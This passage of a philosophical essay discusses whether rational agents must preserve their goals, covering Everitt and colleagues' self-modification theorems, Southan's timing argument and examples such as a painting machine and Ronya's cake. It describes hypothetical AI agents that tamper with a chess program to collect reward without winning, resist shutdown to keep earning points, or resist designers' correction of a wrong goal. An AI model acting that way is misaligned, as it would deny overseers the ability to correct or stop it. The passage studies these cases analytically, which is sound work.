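Everitt and colleagues prove general versions of these results for an agent that can rewrite itself at any step. In their model, each step is worth between 0 and 1 to the agent, and later steps count for less. The hedonistic agent can get the highest possible total by adopting a utility function that gives 1 to everything. If each step counts for 90% as much as the one before, that total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

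A realistic agent may still change itself, for example by making its program faster. But the theorem shows that after any change it makes, it will still choose actions that are optimal by its original utility function. The ignorant agent is indifferent to changing itself because it doesn't foresee the effects, so it might damage itself by accident.

Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface and gets a reward for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. The hedonistic agent types the command and then has no reason to play well. The realistic agent works out that its later self would play badly and win less, so it leaves the function alone. It might still tamper with the chess program to get the reward without winning. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the agent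 can fool itself about the score without changing its goal.

After typing the command, the hedonistic agent might become indifferent to what happens, if it gives 1 point to every future, including those in which somebody switches it off. But if it gets points only while it is running, it has a strong reason to keep running and to stop anyone from restoring its old goal. Everitt and colleagues think either could happen, and they worry most about an agent that has given up its task and cares only about surviving. Such an agent would care about survival because it had abandoned its original goal, not because it needed to survive in order to have a goal.

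These theorems assume that the agent knows what each change would do to it. They also show only what an agent will do if it evaluates the future by its present values, not that a rational agent must evaluate it that way. So they don't refute the timing argument on their own. But the hedonistic machine is a poor example of an agent that doesn't mind losing its goal. It wanted blue walls only as a means to a high score, so it gives them up to get one, and on Tuesday it still wants a high score.

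Southan and colleagues aren't defending an agent of that kind, because they claim only that giving up cake leaves Ronya with no unsatisfied wants, not that it gives her any satisfaction. A critic who judges Tuesday by Monday's goal counts one refusal of cake if Ronya drops the goal and none if she keeps it, and concludes that she should keep it. Southan and colleagues count no failures either way, because if she has dropped the goal by Tuesday, refusing cake isn't a failure at any goal she still has. She is therefore indifferent between keeping the goal and dropping it. But if she counts successes, keeping the goal is better, because it leads to one slice of cake and dropping it leads to none. Most people who want cake want to eat some, but Ronya is indifferent only if what she wants is to avoid failing at her goals.

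An agent would also be indifferent if it didn't look ahead. If the painting machine counted only Monday's points, it would get 10 whether it switched or not. Some critics suspect that the timing argument assumes an agent this short-sighted. Southan denies this, since the argument is about what rationality forbids, not about any particular utility function. Looking one day ahead is enough to give the painting machine a preference.

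Even an agent that looks far ahead can drop any part of its goal that makes no difference to what happens. Suppose a machine's full goal is to paint walls without frightening cats, and it knows that no cat can get into the building before the job is over. It loses nothing by deleting the part about cats until then.

An agent may also do better by dropping one goal for the sake of another. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes the related point that something can help with one of an agent's goals without helping with the whole set. Its example is self-preservation, but the same holds for keeping a goal. Suppose an agent gives 20 points to a blue wall and 100 to a restored painting. The only conservator succeeds 80% of the time, but can read the agent's program and refuses to work for anyone who also wants blue walls. If the agent keeps both goals, it can expect 20 points, and if it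 deletes the goal of a blue wall, it can expect 80. It should therefore delete that goal, even by its present values, which still include the wall.

Everitt and colleagues expect an agent that scores the future by its present values to resist if its designers gave it the wrong goal and try to correct it. If the agent's values are supposed to change as it learns more about what people want, it may even have a reason to make itself stop learning. Designers might therefore prefer an agent that didn't mind losing its goals, if they knew how to build one. Telling it to score each day by that day's values doesn't work, because the painting machine then switches to bare walls. Designers could instead give the machine points for accepting a change, but the number would have to be exactly right, as with the coffee agent's points for being switched off.

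### Goals an agent would drop without loss

In the online discussion *to what degree do we have goals*, a contributor writes that someone who wanted peace on earth would not press a button that removed this desire, but that someone who "wanted" heroin might press a button to remove that desire and would then consider the problem solved.

Peace matters to the first person whether or not they go on wanting it. If they pressed the button, the wars would continue with one fewer person trying to stop them. The second person may want heroin only because the craving is unpleasant, in which case losing the craving is as good as satisfying it, and much safer. They may also have other goals that the craving interferes with.

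Ronya's goal seems closer to the craving than to the wish for peace. Most people who look forward to cake tomorrow want it only if they'll still feel like it. If they wake up with no appetite for cake, they haven't missed anything. Bernard Williams's conditional desires depend on one's being alive, whereas this one depends on one's still having the desire. So Ronya can give up her goal on Monday without harming anything she cares about. The example makes the timing argument look better than it is, because many goals, such as the dying man's wish for his niece to become a nurse, don't depend on one's continuing to have them.

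Critics of the timing argument doubt that an end one would drop so easily is a goal. One gives the example of an employee who tells the boss that finishing a report is their goal but has no desire to finish it, which would be closer to a lie than a goal. This critic thinks a goal is supposed to make a system choose whatever it expects will achieve the goal, and that this should also prevent it from choosing to abandon the goal. Another critic says the agents worth worrying about are those that want something as firmly as Gandhi wanted to avoid murder.

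Southan takes a goal to be an end that an agent intends to bring about, and a terminal goal to be one that it pursues for its own sake. Neither definition requires the agent to protect the goal. An agent that feels neither pleasure nor pain might hold all its terminal goals shallowly, with no inclination to protect them. Southan also doubts that depth of commitment explains why goals need protecting. An altruist who gives everyone's interests equal weight and an egoist who cares only about their own may both be deeply committed, but Southan would want a reason to think that each ought to preserve their outlook.

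People do have shallow goals that they pursue for their own sake. Two children playing cards on a train may both be desperate to win. They count the aces, bluff, and groan when they draw a bad hand. Then the train arrives, they put the cards away, and neither minds that nobody won. Winning was a goal while the game lasted, and it guided how they played. The employee with the report is different because they were never trying to finish it.

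Whether there was a desire behind the children's goal depends on what a desire is. If a desire is a disposition to act, each child wanted to win until the train stopped. If a desire requires pleasure and displeasure, the groans suggest that they had one in this sense too. In either case, being ready to give up a goal doesn't show that there was no desire behind it.

But the first theory also limits how shallow a goal can be. Suppose Marian wants the wall to be blue whether or not she still cares about it tomorrow. If she is disposed to do whatever she believes will make it blue, she is disposed to press the button, since she believes the wall won't be finished otherwise. If she leaves the button alone and isn't making a mistake, she must have had a different goal, such as to paint for as long as she felt like painting.
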